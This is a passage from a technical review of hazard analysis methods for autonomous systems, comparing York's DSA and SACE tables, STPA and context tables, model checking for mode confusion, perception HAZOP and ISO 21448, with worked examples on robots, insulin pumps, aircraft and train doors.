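Applying DSA and the targeted HAZOP to the robots' tasks produced 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and 3 for the building management system. To check for anything they had missed, Osborne and colleagues then carried out a full HAZOP-UML, which applied the guidewords to every logical point in the activity diagrams. It took a great deal of time and ran to 834 lines, but it added no new requirements for the robots.

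This is good evidence that analysts can skip many of the guidewords without losing much. It is weaker evidence of how much work DSA saves, because the paper doesn't give a line count for DSA or the hours spent on either analysis. The result also covers only the requirements for the robots, so the longer analysis may have found something new for the building system or the central server.

A more serious limitation is that both analyses used the same activity diagrams. If the diagrams left out a wet floor, neither analysis would have found the danger, and the two would still have agreed. The comparison therefore tests whether DSA searches the diagrams efficiently, not whether they are complete. Osborne and colleagues also developed the method, the robots and the comparison themselves.

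They do not claim that the method works for other systems. They tried it on a single robot system in a building they could control, and planned to apply it outdoors, to several robots at once, and to robots that work alongside people. A stronger test would give two independent teams the same design, containing hazards known only to the organisers, and compare how many hazards each team found and how long it took.

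### Hazardous scenarios in SACE

SACE, the York guidance on autonomous systems, uses the same kind of table. The guidance is meant to help developers build a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hawkins and colleagues issued version 1.1 in July 2026. Most of the changes are to the last of its eight stages, which covers verification. The analysis of decisions in the second stage has barely changed since 2022.

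In that second stage, analysts give each operating scenario a start and an end and divide it into steps. They write every understanding point as a yes/no question, such as "Is there an obstacle in the robot's planned path?" For each decision point, they then combine the real states, belief states and options, and work out the outcomes. They can also rate the severity of an outcome. A robot that runs into an adult may cause a bruise, but the same collision could break a small child's bones. A wet floor could make either injury worse by lengthening the braking distance.

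The insulin pump mentioned earlier has four options: it can increase the infusion, decrease it, maintain it or stop. If the patient's blood sugar can be rising, steady or falling, and the pump can believe any of the three, a full table has 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 rows. Four of them show the range:

| Blood sugar | Pump believes | Option | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Maintain | Sugar may rise to an unsafe level |
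| Rising | Falling | Decrease | Sugar rises faster |
| Falling | Rising | Increase | Sugar may fall to an unsafe level |
| Falling | Falling | Decrease | Safe if the change is large enough |

SACE's examples cover the pump that maintains or decreases the infusion while blood sugar is rising. Hawkins and colleagues warn that an unnecessary decrease could be fatal if the patient has other health problems or no clinician notices it. The examples omit the third row, although dangerously low blood sugar is usually the more urgent emergency.

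SACE drops the belief column after the analysis because it treats beliefs only as hypothesised causes. The hazardous scenario for the pump consists of the task (monitoring blood sugar), the real state (rising) and the decision (maintain the infusion). The note that excludes beliefs was not new in 2026, as Hawkins and colleagues had included it in the same words in version 1 in July 2022. The DSA paper describes hazardous scenarios in the same form.

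Leaving out the belief makes the list shorter, because a pump that detects the rise but does nothing and a pump that doesn't detect it are listed as the same scenario. Engineers need to know which of these happened to fix the pump. SACE keeps this information by requiring developers to document the full decision analysis separately from the list of scenarios.

The next stage turns the scenarios into requirements for the system's visible behaviour. A requirement that a robot "shall be aware" of blind corners belongs with the later, more detailed requirements for particular components, because nobody can observe awareness from outside.

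A mitigation can also cause a hazard already in the table. SACE suggests that a pump that loses contact with the patient's electronic records might keep its infusion rate fixed until the connection returns or a healthcare professional intervenes. This restriction forces the pump to maintain the infusion, which is the hazardous choice if blood sugar is rising. It may still be sensible, but it depends on someone noticing in time. SACE also gives an example requirement that the pump's alarms must not needlessly distract intensive-care nurses, so the designers can't simply make the alarm louder. Analysts should check every mitigation against the whole table, including the rows it was not meant to fix.

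### An unaware robot that changes path

The DSA paper and SACE give different verdicts on a robot that changes its path without knowing about the danger ahead. Osborne and colleagues rate this as safe but based on a false understanding. SACE's table, which concerns an object in the robot's path, marks the same combination "Not possible" in both editions.

The disagreement comes mainly from how each table describes the option. In the DSA table, the robot takes "an alternative route", which it could do for many reasons, such as a forbidden zone or a new destination. In the SACE table, it changes path to keep a safe distance from the object, which it can't do unless it believes the object is there.

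The DSA description is better. An option should be something the machine physically does, because the object is equally safe whatever the robot's reason for turning away. SACE is also inconsistent, because its table allows the unaware robot to slow down or stop, which it would have no more reason to do than to change path. Analysts who mark the row as impossible would also overlook a robot that has avoided the object by luck and may hit it on the way back.

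SACE treats stopping more carefully than the DSA table does. It rates a robot that stops and waits as a possible obstruction, whether or not the robot knows about the object, while the DSA table lists the same choice at a blind corner as "safe but inefficient". A robot stopped in a corridor could slow an evacuation. However, SACE's published extract has no rows for false alarms, even though its text discusses the danger of an unnecessary stop at a roundabout.

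### How fast the table grows

A yes/no variable has two real values and two believed values. With n such variables there are 2ⁿ real states and 2ⁿ belief states, so with k options a complete table has

rows = 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ × k = 4ⁿ × k

Every extra variable multiplies the number of rows by four. With four options, the table grows as follows:

| Yes/no variables | Rows in the full table | Pairs of real state and option |
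|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 | 32 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 6 | 16,384 | 256 |

A single decision point with four variables needs more rows than the 834 lines of the full HAZOP-UML. If the analysts treated all six of the robot's special situations as variables at one decision point, they would need nearly twenty times as many rows as the HAZOP-UML has lines.

The blind-corner example avoids this growth by using fewer states than its heading implies. The heading lists two variables, the corner and the static object, which would require 64 rows. The table has only one pair of truth values, enough for 16 rows, 14 of which appear in the extract. Osborne and colleagues explain that "true" means a blind corner is present. If the object is always there, row 13 can't be right, because a robot that continues at full speed where there is no corner will hit an object in its path.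 The robot may deal with visible objects at a separate decision point, since Osborne and colleagues treat a static object as a separate special situation, but the table doesn't show this.

Alternatively, "true" could mean that the corner and the object are both there. Then "false" covers three different worlds: a corner with nothing behind it, an object in plain view and an empty corridor. Under this reading, the table also has no row for the most common dangerous belief, in which the robot knows about the corner but not the object. A robot can't see around a blind corner, so it may not know about the object unless another robot or the server has reported it. Requirement 2, which makes the robot slow down, is mainly useful in this state.

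However, analysts don't have to judge every row separately. The outcome depends on the real state and the action, so they need to rate only each pair of state and action, which takes 16 judgements for two variables instead of 64. A program can then fill in each row of the full table by looking up the action's rating in the real state, which shows whether it is safe, and in the believed state, which shows whether it would be safe if the belief were true.

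In row 9, for example, continuing at full speed is safe in the real corridor but would be hazardous at the corner the robot believes is there, so the program would flag the decision as reckless even though it turned out well. The program could also flag every row in which the real and believed states differ, which would catch the lucky detour in row 7. Rows with the same real state and option would always get the same verdict on the real outcome, so a sudden stop where there is no corner would be rated the same whatever the robot believed. The method would not by itself reconcile row 12 with rows 4 and 8, because their real states differ.

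### Beliefs that are not yes or no

Many systems hold a probability or an estimate, which a yes/no table can represent only roughly. Analysts can divide probabilities into bands at the points where the system's decision changes. Suppose the delivery robot slows down when its estimated chance of a blind corner exceeds 10 percent and takes another route when that estimate exceeds 60 percent. Three bands of belief, two real states and four options give 24 rows, which is still manageable.

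The bands can mislead analysts about the cause of an accident. In the earlier junction example, the car entered when it estimated a 1.2 percent chance that a cyclist was there. If a cyclist was there, a table with bands would record a miss, which would lead engineers to suspect the detector, although the fault may lie in the car's threshold for entering.

Estimates of distance are harder to divide into states. A table covering one distance and four options needs 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 rows if the real and believed distances are each divided into five bands. Errors within a band also don't appear in the table. Suppose one band runs from 100 to 200 metres, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second believes that a stationary vehicle is 190 metres ahead when it is really 110 metres ahead. This belief would count as true, yet the car would have to brake at about 4.1 metres per second squared to stop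 in time, compared with only 2.4 if the vehicle were 190 metres ahead. Analysts can choose narrower bands near the distances at which braking becomes urgent, but those distances change with speed.

### Decisions in sequence

A DSA table covers one decision at a time, and Osborne and colleagues left consecutive and simultaneous decisions for later work. This limit matters for the insulin pump because injected insulin takes time to work and keeps lowering blood sugar for hours. Suppose a patient needs 2 extra units, and the pump checks blood sugar every 15 minutes and gives 2 units whenever it is high. If the first dose takes an hour to have much effect, the pump may give four doses before the level falls, for a total of 8 units instead of 2. At each check the pump correctly believes that blood sugar is high, so a table with blood sugar as its only variable would rate all four decisions as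 correct.

Adding "insulin still active in the body" as a variable would expose this particular danger, but in general analysts would have to consider whole sequences of decisions. Three consecutive decisions, each with 16 rows, can combine in 16³ = 4,096 ways, even without accounting for how one action changes the next state. Some of these combinations can't happen (for example, a robot that has taken another route won't reach the same corner a moment later), but working out which ones to remove is a large task.

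*A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (2022) includes sequences from the start. ("Doxastic" means concerning belief.) It defines a *belief formation function*, which takes everything the system has perceived so far, together with its current knowledge, and gives its belief. It then models the system as playing a zero-sum game against its environment. If engineers have fixed which beliefs the system can hold, they can calculate whether decisions based on those beliefs would achieve its goals in the intended setting. The approach can deal with the pump's repeated doses only if someone first writes a formal model of the patient. A DSA table requires much less preparation, and a nurse or a building manager can check it.

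### Variables that nobody listed

Enumerating every case can't reveal a variable that the analysts left out. Osborne and colleagues stress that a complete ODM and well-defined tasks were essential to their results. SACE gives the example of walls and doors in an office. If the model includes a door but not its material, the analysts may overlook a translucent door that lidar can't detect.

Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues argue that older safety analysis methods are particularly weak here because engineers developed them for automatic machines with a narrow job. Those methods don't help analysts find "non-mission interactions", which are encounters with features of the environment unrelated to the robot's assigned work. Such encounters may make up most of what an autonomous mobile robot has to deal with. A delivery robot's mission concerns packages, rooms and recipients, but it will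 also come across water on the floor, bags and visitors who have never seen a robot.

SACE tells analysts to consider non-mission interactions, but also warns that too much detail can make the analysis unmanageable. For example, adding wet floors to a table with two variables and four options increases it from 64 rows to 256, and then adding translucent doors increases it to 1,024. Analysts therefore have a strong incentive to leave variables out, and the finished table does not show what is missing.

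Some variables missing from the analysis already appear as assumptions. For example, the delivery task assumes that the robot has enough battery charge. The robot's belief about its battery can be wrong too, and a detour around a blind corner uses more charge than the direct route. A robot that wrongly believed it had enough could take the "correct" option in row 3 and then run out of power in a fire exit. Asking what would happen if each precondition were false is an easy way to find missing variables.

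Formal methods don't remove the gap between a system's beliefs and the real world. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses which beliefs a system needs to choose well, but only within a world the designers specified in advance. It leaves the difference between that world and the real one to later design steps.

### Use and criticism since 2022

*Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes a later application of York's SACE guidance in nuclear decommissioning. The system is a robotic glovebox, a sealed chamber in which a robot with AI software would help to prepare and process nuclear material. This setting is much more hazardous than a university corridor, and the application suggests that engineers outside York find the process usable. However, Hawkins and Osborne co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent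 test, and the safety case covered an early design.

McDermid and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that people had more experience with AMLAS, York's companion guidance for machine-learning components, than with SACE. They also admitted that their guidance was imprecise about how much evidence a safety case needs. They placed DSA with the analysis of decisions that would be bad even with a perfect world model, not with their separate analysis of errors in that model. This placement is odd because half of the possible rows in a DSA table contain a false belief. A developer needs both analyses, because a DSA table shows that a missed corner is dangerous but not which fault in a sensor or a neural network would cause the miss.

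Another criticism, made in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), is that SACE encourages developers to test a wide range of scenarios in simulation but gives little guidance on how to do it. The objection is fair, because SACE relies on such scenarios both to discover risks in its second stage and to test the finished system. Automatic generation could help with combinations that analysts wouldn't think of, such as a child, a wet floor and a false alarm at the same moment. But it can't produce a feature that the simulator doesn't contain, so if the simulator has no glass doors, someone still has to notice that the building has them.

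## Tracing unsafe actions to wrong process models and misperceptions

A table of choices shows which decisions would be dangerous, but engineers also need to know what could make a system make them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers both steps. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent, identify which commands could lead to those losses, and then look for the false beliefs and other faults that could produce the commands. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain the method in a handbook for practising engineers.

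STPA treats safety as a control problem, and broken parts as only one cause of unsafe control. Before the Warsaw accident, for example, analysts could have asked what might make the software withhold reverse thrust on a runway.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

A *loss* is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive data. Analysts then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to these losses and that the designers can influence. Wind can carry radioactive material from a nuclear power plant to a city, but engineers can't control the wind, so the hazard is the release of the material.

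Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards that don't mention individual components. If analysts listed "brake failure" as a hazard, they could overlook cases where the brakes work but never receive a command.

The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. A controller can be a program, a pilot or an air traffic control centre. Each controller has a *control algorithm*, the rule for choosing commands, and a process model, which corresponds to the belief state.

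Analysts can use a controller's duties to work out what its process model must include. The handbook's main example is a unit that controls an airliner's wheel brakes. One of its duties is to brake automatically after landing, so its process model must include whether the aircraft has landed, and it needs feedback such as a signal that there is weight on the wheels. If the diagram shows a duty but no feedback to support it, the engineers have found a likely cause of false beliefs before building the system.

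### Unsafe commands to an aircraft's brakes

An *unsafe control action* is a command, or the lack of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds:

| Kind | Example for the automatic brakes |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command | It does not brake after landing, although the crew has switched on automatic braking |
| It gives a command | It brakes during a normal take-off |
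| It gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | It brakes too long after touchdown |
| It stops a command too soon or continues it too long | It releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

The second kind includes commands of the wrong strength or direction, such as braking too gently or on one side only. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds "provably complete". That is plausible for the form of a command, but analysts may still miss contexts in which a command is dangerous.

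The context of an unsafe action must describe the real world. "The unit brakes during a normal take-off" is correct, but "the unit brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is a mistake because it includes a cause. A programming error could also make the unit brake during take-off and put the aircraft in the same danger, but analysts who had already written the false belief into the description might never look for that error.

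Analysts look for causes in the last step. The controller may have failed physically, its algorithm may be faulty, another controller may have sent it an unsafe instruction, or its process model may be wrong. There are four possible reasons for a wrong process model:

- The controller receives incorrect feedback.
- It receives correct feedback but misinterprets or ignores it.
- The feedback arrives late or not at all.
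- The designers never provided the feedback.

The braking unit may fail to brake after landing because it believes the aircraft has already stopped. Anti-skid software rapidly releases and reapplies the brakes to keep the wheels from locking, and the measured wheel speed may briefly fall to zero while this happens. The wheel speed reading is accurate, but the aircraft is still moving.

The unit may also believe that the aircraft is still in the air. Analysts then have to explain why no touchdown signal arrived even though the aircraft was on the ground. On a wet runway, the wheels may slide on a film of water without turning. In a crosswind, one leg may touch down before the other. The sensors may have failed, or software that smooths the wheel-speed signal may have delayed it.

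Smoothing would help with the first scenario by removing the brief zero readings that make the unit believe the aircraft has stopped, but it would worsen the second by delaying the signal that the wheels have started to turn. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft covers 35 metres of runway during a half-second delay. An engineer who dealt with one cause at a time could easily miss this conflict, so Leveson and Thomas ask for whole scenarios instead of lists of separate causes.

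A correct belief and a correct command can still end in a loss. For example, the brakes may not respond because the hydraulic pressure is too low, or because the crew earlier switched them to a mode that bypasses the unit. The unit may then form a false belief if its software assumes that the brakes responded to its first command and doesn't send another.

The method also covers deliberate attacks if the analyst asks how an adversary could produce the same feedback. For example, an adversary who falsified the wheel-speed signal would cause the same false belief as a wet runway.

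### Train doors and context tables

Leveson and Thomas rely on the analyst to think of dangerous contexts. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) describes a more systematic procedure that uses a *context table*, a list of the real conditions in which a controller might give a command. Its example is a train door controller with three hazards: the doors close on someone, the doors open while the train is moving or away from a platform, and people cannot get out in an emergency.

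The hazards determine the variables. The controller must know whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether there is an emergency and whether someone is in the doorway. Thomas uses one table for giving the "open" command and another for not giving it. Together they come to this:

| Train | Emergency? | At a platform? | Opening the doors | Not opening them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
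| Moving | No | Either | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Moving | Yes | Either | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Hazardous only if late | Hazardous |
| Stopped | No | No | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | No | Yes | Not hazardous | Hazardous if someone is in the doorway |

The second row depends on the assumption that passengers can escape into the next carriage. If they can't, both choices are dangerous during a fire on a moving train, and no door controller can solve the problem. The table therefore also implies that the carriages must be designed to let passengers escape from one to the next.

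Thomas introduces the controller's belief only after the table, as a possible cause of each hazardous command. For instance, the doors may close on a passenger because the controller believes the doorway is clear, and it may believe this because a sensor has failed, the signal is late or the designers left the sensor out.

In a doctoral thesis with the same title, Thomas (2013) shows how to derive dangerous false beliefs from the tables. Analysts take a hazardous row and find the conditions that would have made the command right. For example, a command to open the doors away from a platform would have been right if the train had been at a platform or if there had been an emergency. The controller may therefore give that command because it wrongly believes one of these conditions holds.

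This derivation also shows which false beliefs do no harm. The thesis gives the example of a controller that believes the train is away from the platform when it is there, and suggests that this error may not cause any of the hazards. Designers could then make the controller assume the train is away from a platform whenever the platform sensor sends no signal.

But the thesis also lists this false belief as a cause of a hazard. If someone is caught in the doorway at a platform, a controller that believes there is no platform will not reopen the doors. The error is harmless only while the doorway is clear, so the "safe" assumption needs an exception for a blocked door. Whether an error in one variable is harmless usually depends on the other variables.

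Analysts trace the false belief back to the sensor. If the controller doesn't register an emergency during a fire, the smoke sensor may have stopped working during years without a fire, other gases may have overwhelmed it, or it may be the wrong type for this kind of fire. The thesis turns these causes into requirements, such as testing the sensor at fixed intervals and adding a lever that passengers can pull.

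### Real conditions first, or both states together

Decision Safety Analysis (DSA), the York method, lists the real state and the belief side by side. For the train doors, with four yes/no variables and a choice between opening and not opening, a full table of that kind would have 4⁴ × 2 = 512 rows. Thomas covers the same choices in two tables of five rows each. These tables are shorter mainly because Thomas leaves beliefs out until there is a hazard to explain, and also because rows are merged when a variable makes no difference.

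The drawback is that analysts do not examine combinations that end well. Suppose the controller believes the train is moving and opens the doors anyway, but the train is standing at a platform. In the context table, opening the doors at a platform is not hazardous, so nobody asks what the controller believed. A York table would include this combination, and comparing the decision with the belief would show that the decision was reckless.

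STPA can still find the underlying fault through the row for opening the doors of a moving train. That row is hazardous, and analysts must consider a faulty control algorithm as one of its possible causes. Thomas's order is more practical for a first search through a large design, but the York table is more useful for interpreting a test in which the doors opened at a platform and everything seemed fine.

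The description of an unsafe control action, like that of a hazardous scenario in York's SACE guidance, includes the real state but not the system's belief about it.

### Comparing an autopilot with a pilot's picture of it

When people and automation share control, the person's process model, which psychologists call a *mental model*, has to match the automation as well as the outside world. *Mode confusion* occurs when an operator believes a machine is in one mode when it is in another. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes a way to search for such mismatches automatically.

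The example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function meant to stop the climb there. Shortly before 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a levelling-off mode and, as designed, disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb.

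This adjustment cancelled the levelling-off mode, and altitude capture was no longer armed, so the aircraft would now climb without limit. The only warning was a blank window on a display. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." This was a second false belief, because altitude capture had armed and then switched itself off. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, where it could have met other traffic.

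Rushby wrote two simple models and ran them side by side. The model of the autopilot records its current mode and whether altitude capture is armed. The model of the pilot records only whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude. A pilot could reasonably hold this simpler picture, in which altitude capture stays on until the aircraft arrives or the pilot turns it off. The two models agree when

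pilot expects a level-off = (altitude capture is armed) or (levelling-off mode is on)

A *model checker* is a program that tries every possible sequence of events and reports any that breaks such a condition. In 0.24 seconds, it found the sequence from the simulator, in which the pilot arms altitude capture, the aircraft gets close to the altitude, and the pilot selects a new rate of climb.

Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by examining a specification by hand, and proposed keeping altitude capture armed until the aircraft reached the target altitude. When Rushby tested that repair, the program found a new surprise. If the pilot told the autopilot to hold its present altitude during the climb, the repaired design would disarm altitude capture, but the pilot would still expect it to work later.

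Rushby corrected this too, and a third surprise appeared. Pressing the capture button again close to the target altitude disarmed the function, but the aircraft carried on levelling off. After Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, the program explored all seven reachable states and found no further differences.

The later runs are the best evidence for the method, because the program found a flaw in a repair that experts had proposed after careful study. Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose expectation could change at any moment. If a light showed whether altitude capture was armed, and the pilot checked it before every action, the pilot's expectation always matched the autopilot after each action. Without the light, the program found many mismatches.

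Seven states are very few, although Rushby notes that engineers routinely check tens of millions of states in hardware designs. The more serious limit is that analysts have to guess the pilot's mental model. Rushby argues that this is acceptable for finding error-prone designs, since a plausible model, perhaps taken from training manuals, is enough. But a search that finds no mismatch shows only that the design fits the assumed model, not necessarily the model of a pilot who is overloaded or has learned the system differently. Rushby also did not know whether the model of the autopilot matched the real autopilot.

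The search also reveals differences between two models without showing whether they could hurt anyone, so analysts still have to connect each difference to a hazard, as they do in STPA. A pilot who is wrong about the mode while climbing towards occupied airspace is in more danger than one who is wrong about it on the ground.

In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, Bredereke gives an automated wheelchair as an example from outside aviation. When the chair turns while moving forwards, its back swings outwards and may hit an obstacle behind the user's head. The automation prevents this by changing direction or speed. The user, who hasn't noticed the obstacle, finds that the chair doesn't move the way the controls should make it move. In this case the user, rather than the automation, has a false belief about the obstacle.

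### From a hazard to a requirement on perception

STPA may show that a car leaves its lane because its belief about the road ahead is wrong. The team that builds the camera software then needs to know how accurate that belief must be. Molloy and McDermid accept STPA for the vehicle as a whole, but they consider perception a flow of information and recommend analysing it with a version of HAZOP, the guideword method that the York researchers also use. They call a dangerous difference between the system's model and the real world a "hazardous internal system state".

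They adapted the traditional guidewords to perception. "No" means a miss, "as well as" a false alarm, "other than" a wrong class, and "reverse" a change of sign, such as a wrong direction of travel. They added "intermittent" for objects that the software detects in only some images, and dropped "before" and "after" because the order in which the software finds objects doesn't matter for the finished model.

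Analysts apply the guidewords to each piece of information a function needs, within a described driving scenario. Molloy and McDermid analyze a system that keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed. The system must estimate how sharply the road will bend. If it overestimates the bend, the car slows down more than necessary and other drivers may cut in ahead of it. If it underestimates the bend, the car arrives too fast and may cross into oncoming traffic.

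The published tables list such hazards and their causes but leave out the column for requirements. For the bend, simple physics can supply one. A car travelling at speed v around a bend of radius r has a sideways acceleration of v² / r. Molloy and McDermid cite a limit of 3 metres per second squared for normal operation. Suppose the designers make the car choose its speed so that this acceleration will be 2.5. If it believes that the radius is r̂ while the real radius is r, its real acceleration will be

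a = 2.5 × r̂ / r

This stays within the limit only if r̂ is no more than 1.2 times r, so the software may overestimate the radius by at most 20 percent. If a bend's real radius is 300 metres and the software estimates 400, the car enters at about 32 metres per second and its sideways acceleration is about 3.3 metres per second squared.

Underestimates of the radius don't need as strict a limit, because they only make the car slow. Requiring the estimate to be "accurate to within 20 percent" would be stricter than necessary for underestimates, and limiting only the average error would allow some dangerous overestimates. The designers could also relax the requirement by making the car take bends more slowly.

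Some requirements concern impossible values. For example, the software should detect and reject a negative distance to the vehicle ahead. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths, partly because it did not respond to impossible values. Schiaparelli's negative altitude was the same kind of error.

For misses and false alarms, the requirement is usually a rate. Rick Salay and colleagues, who analyse what they call hazardous misperceptions, use them to link a safety requirement for the whole vehicle to a performance requirement for its perception software. The junction example shows why the link is necessary. Suppose the company tolerates one collision with a cyclist in 10 million approaches. A cyclist is present on 10 percent of approaches, and entering the junction then causes a collision half the time. If m is the chance that the car misses a cyclist throughout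 its approach, then

0.1 × m × 0.5 ≤ 10⁻⁷, so m ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁶

The car may miss two cyclists in a million, but how often the detector may miss one in a single image depends on whether its errors occur together. If the car records ten images during its approach and enters only when all ten show no cyclist, a detector with independent errors could miss the cyclist in 27 percent of images and still meet the target. If its errors always occur together, it may miss the cyclist in only 0.0002 percent of images. A useful requirement therefore has to limit the pattern of errors that causes the car to enter, which here is ten misses in a row.

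Testing such a requirement takes a lot of data. By a standard statistical rule, testers would need about 1.5 million independent encounters with cyclists, with no misses, to be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below two in a million.

### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

Car makers deal with many of these problems under ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers hazards that can occur when nothing has malfunctioned, including those caused by foreseeable misuse. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics and software.

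The standard divides the cause into a *functional insufficiency*, which is a weakness in a function's specification or performance, and a *triggering condition*, which is something in the driving scenario that turns this weakness into hazardous behaviour. The Tesla that mistook a low yellow moon for an amber traffic light had a weakness in its classification software, and the moon was the triggering condition. The ban on emergency braking in Uber's test car was a weakness in the specification.

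This distinction gives engineers two ways to reduce the risk. They can improve the function, or they can keep the car out of the triggering condition by restricting its operational domain model (ODM). If a detector misses cyclists in fog, the company could retrain it or stop operating the car in fog. The second remedy works only if the car can recognise fog.

STPA scenarios also contain an insufficiency and a triggering condition, though not under those names. In the aircraft example, the insufficiency is that the brake unit treats a momentary zero reading as a stop, and the triggering condition is a runway slippery enough to set off the anti-skid software. A team can therefore use STPA to look for scenarios and ISO 21448's terms to organise them.

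ISO 21448 also classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or non-hazardous. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover unknown ones through analysis and testing. It is hard to decide when to stop, since nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown. Molloy and McDermid wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether the SOTIF methods were rich enough for increasingly complex systems.

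### Too many scenarios

One objection to all these methods is that they take too much work. Ten yes/no variables produce 1,024 contexts for each command, and analysts still have to look for causes after that. Molloy and McDermid warn of a "combinatorial explosion" in their own method, because analysts have to combine functions, guidewords and driving situations.

The usual way to limit the work is to start with a coarse model and add detail only where it matters. For example, Leveson and Thomas first treat the flight crew as a single controller and separate the individual pilots later. The method in Thomas's thesis also avoids repeated work by collecting the false beliefs first. A false belief that there is no emergency may explain several hazardous commands, but analysts need to find out only once why a controller might hold it.

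These replies are reasonable for a door controller, whose variables have a few clear values. They help less with a car's perception software, because a cyclist can appear at any distance, in any light and behind any obstacle. A coarse variable such as "cyclist present" keeps the table short but leaves most of the difficulty for the search for causes.

### Dependence on the analyst

A program can generate every combination of controller, command and context, but people have to decide which combinations are dangerous. Thomas argues in the thesis that they only need to trim the generated list because it already contains every hazardous command, but this is true only for the variables and values that somebody has entered. York's tables have the same limit. Thomas also acknowledges that people still have to find many of the causes behind each false belief.

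A slip in the thesis's analysis of train doors carries over from one table to the next. The first table gives "controller incorrectly believes train is moving" as the reason a controller might open the doors of a moving train. That belief would be true and would keep the doors shut, so the entry should be "stopped". The next table lists scenarios for six false beliefs but omits the belief that a moving train has stopped, which is probably the most dangerous error a door controller could make.

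A program that followed the rules would not have made this mistake, which is a reason to automate the step. The tables also make the mistake easy to find, because each false belief is listed next to the command it is meant to explain. According to Thomas's report, older methods depend on the analyst at least as much. In one published fault tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the analysts left out the possibility that the air traffic controller doesn't notice a warning.

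Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some comparisons, the analysts had not been told about an accident that had already happened, and only those using STPA found its cause. Such blind tests are the right kind of evidence, but their handbook gives no figures for them and deliberately omits references, and its authors developed the method. The claim may be right, but the handbook alone does not establish it.

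The thesis reports that context tables for spacecraft and air transport revealed safety requirements that nobody had considered during normal development. This is encouraging, but the thesis has no comparison group, so it can't show how many requirements another careful review would have found. Molloy and McDermid are more reserved. In their experience, STPA has limitations when a driver and a car share control, although analysts can extend its models to address these limitations.

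### The lack of probabilities

STPA does not estimate how likely any scenario is. Leveson and Thomas defend this choice, describing STPA as a worst-case method and telling analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even if a backup system should prevent the accident. In their experience, engineers on real projects often dismiss plausible scenarios early on as extremely unlikely.

One example is an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. If the fleet had flown 10,000 hours in those two weeks, the expected number of ventings at the calculated rate would have been 0.001.

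Thomas's report also argues that software with a flawed requirement does the wrong thing every time the relevant situation occurs, rather than failing at random. An estimate that a requirement has a 5 percent chance of being flawed therefore describes the engineers' ignorance, and Thomas would rather they examined the requirement.

This is convincing for the Warsaw lock or the ban on emergency braking in Uber's car, where engineers could have read the rule and changed it. It is much less convincing for perception. A detector that misses 2 percent of cyclists has no single flawed line of code to correct, and engineers don't control how many cyclists are at a junction. Misses and false alarms can both cause a collision in the worst case, so engineers can't use a worst-case analysis to choose how sensitive to make the detector.

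In the battery example, one estimate was badly wrong, which is a reason to check estimates against experience. For a learned detector, engineers can use STPA to find the errors that matter and then measure how often those errors occur. Leveson and Thomas's warning still applies to the order of these steps, because a team that removes scenarios that seem improbable before measuring anything may never collect the data that would show the mistake.

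## Proving safety when the controller acts on beliefs

Hazard analysis can identify the false beliefs that might make a system do harm. Engineers can sometimes also prove mathematically that a controller stays safe as long as the error in its beliefs stays within a stated limit. Such a proof covers every possible run of a model of the system, including runs that no tester would try. As with the earlier calculations for sensor attacks, the result holds for a real machine only if its errors stay within that limit.

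### An aircraft with a true and a perceived altitude

Many proofs about vehicles leave out beliefs and have the controller respond directly to the real altitude or distance. *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) presents d4L, a logic that includes beliefs. It extends differential dynamic logic (dL), which engineers use to prove facts about machines that move continuously while their software makes discrete decisions.

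Their example is an aircraft that climbs or descends at 1,000 feet per second. (No airliner descends that fast, but the figure keeps the arithmetic easy.) The pilot makes a new choice at least once a second. In dL, without beliefs, the safety claim has this form:

above ground → [(control; physics)*] above ground

The star means that control and physics can repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The control rule lets the pilot climb at any time but descend only from a real altitude above 1,000 feet. A descent lasts at most a second before the pilot chooses again, so the aircraft can't reach the ground.

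A real pilot can't follow this rule, because an altimeter shows only an approximate altitude. d4L therefore has two variables, alt for the real altitude and altₐ for the perceived one. Movement changes only alt and learning changes only altₐ, so the aircraft can sink while the pilot's belief stays the same.

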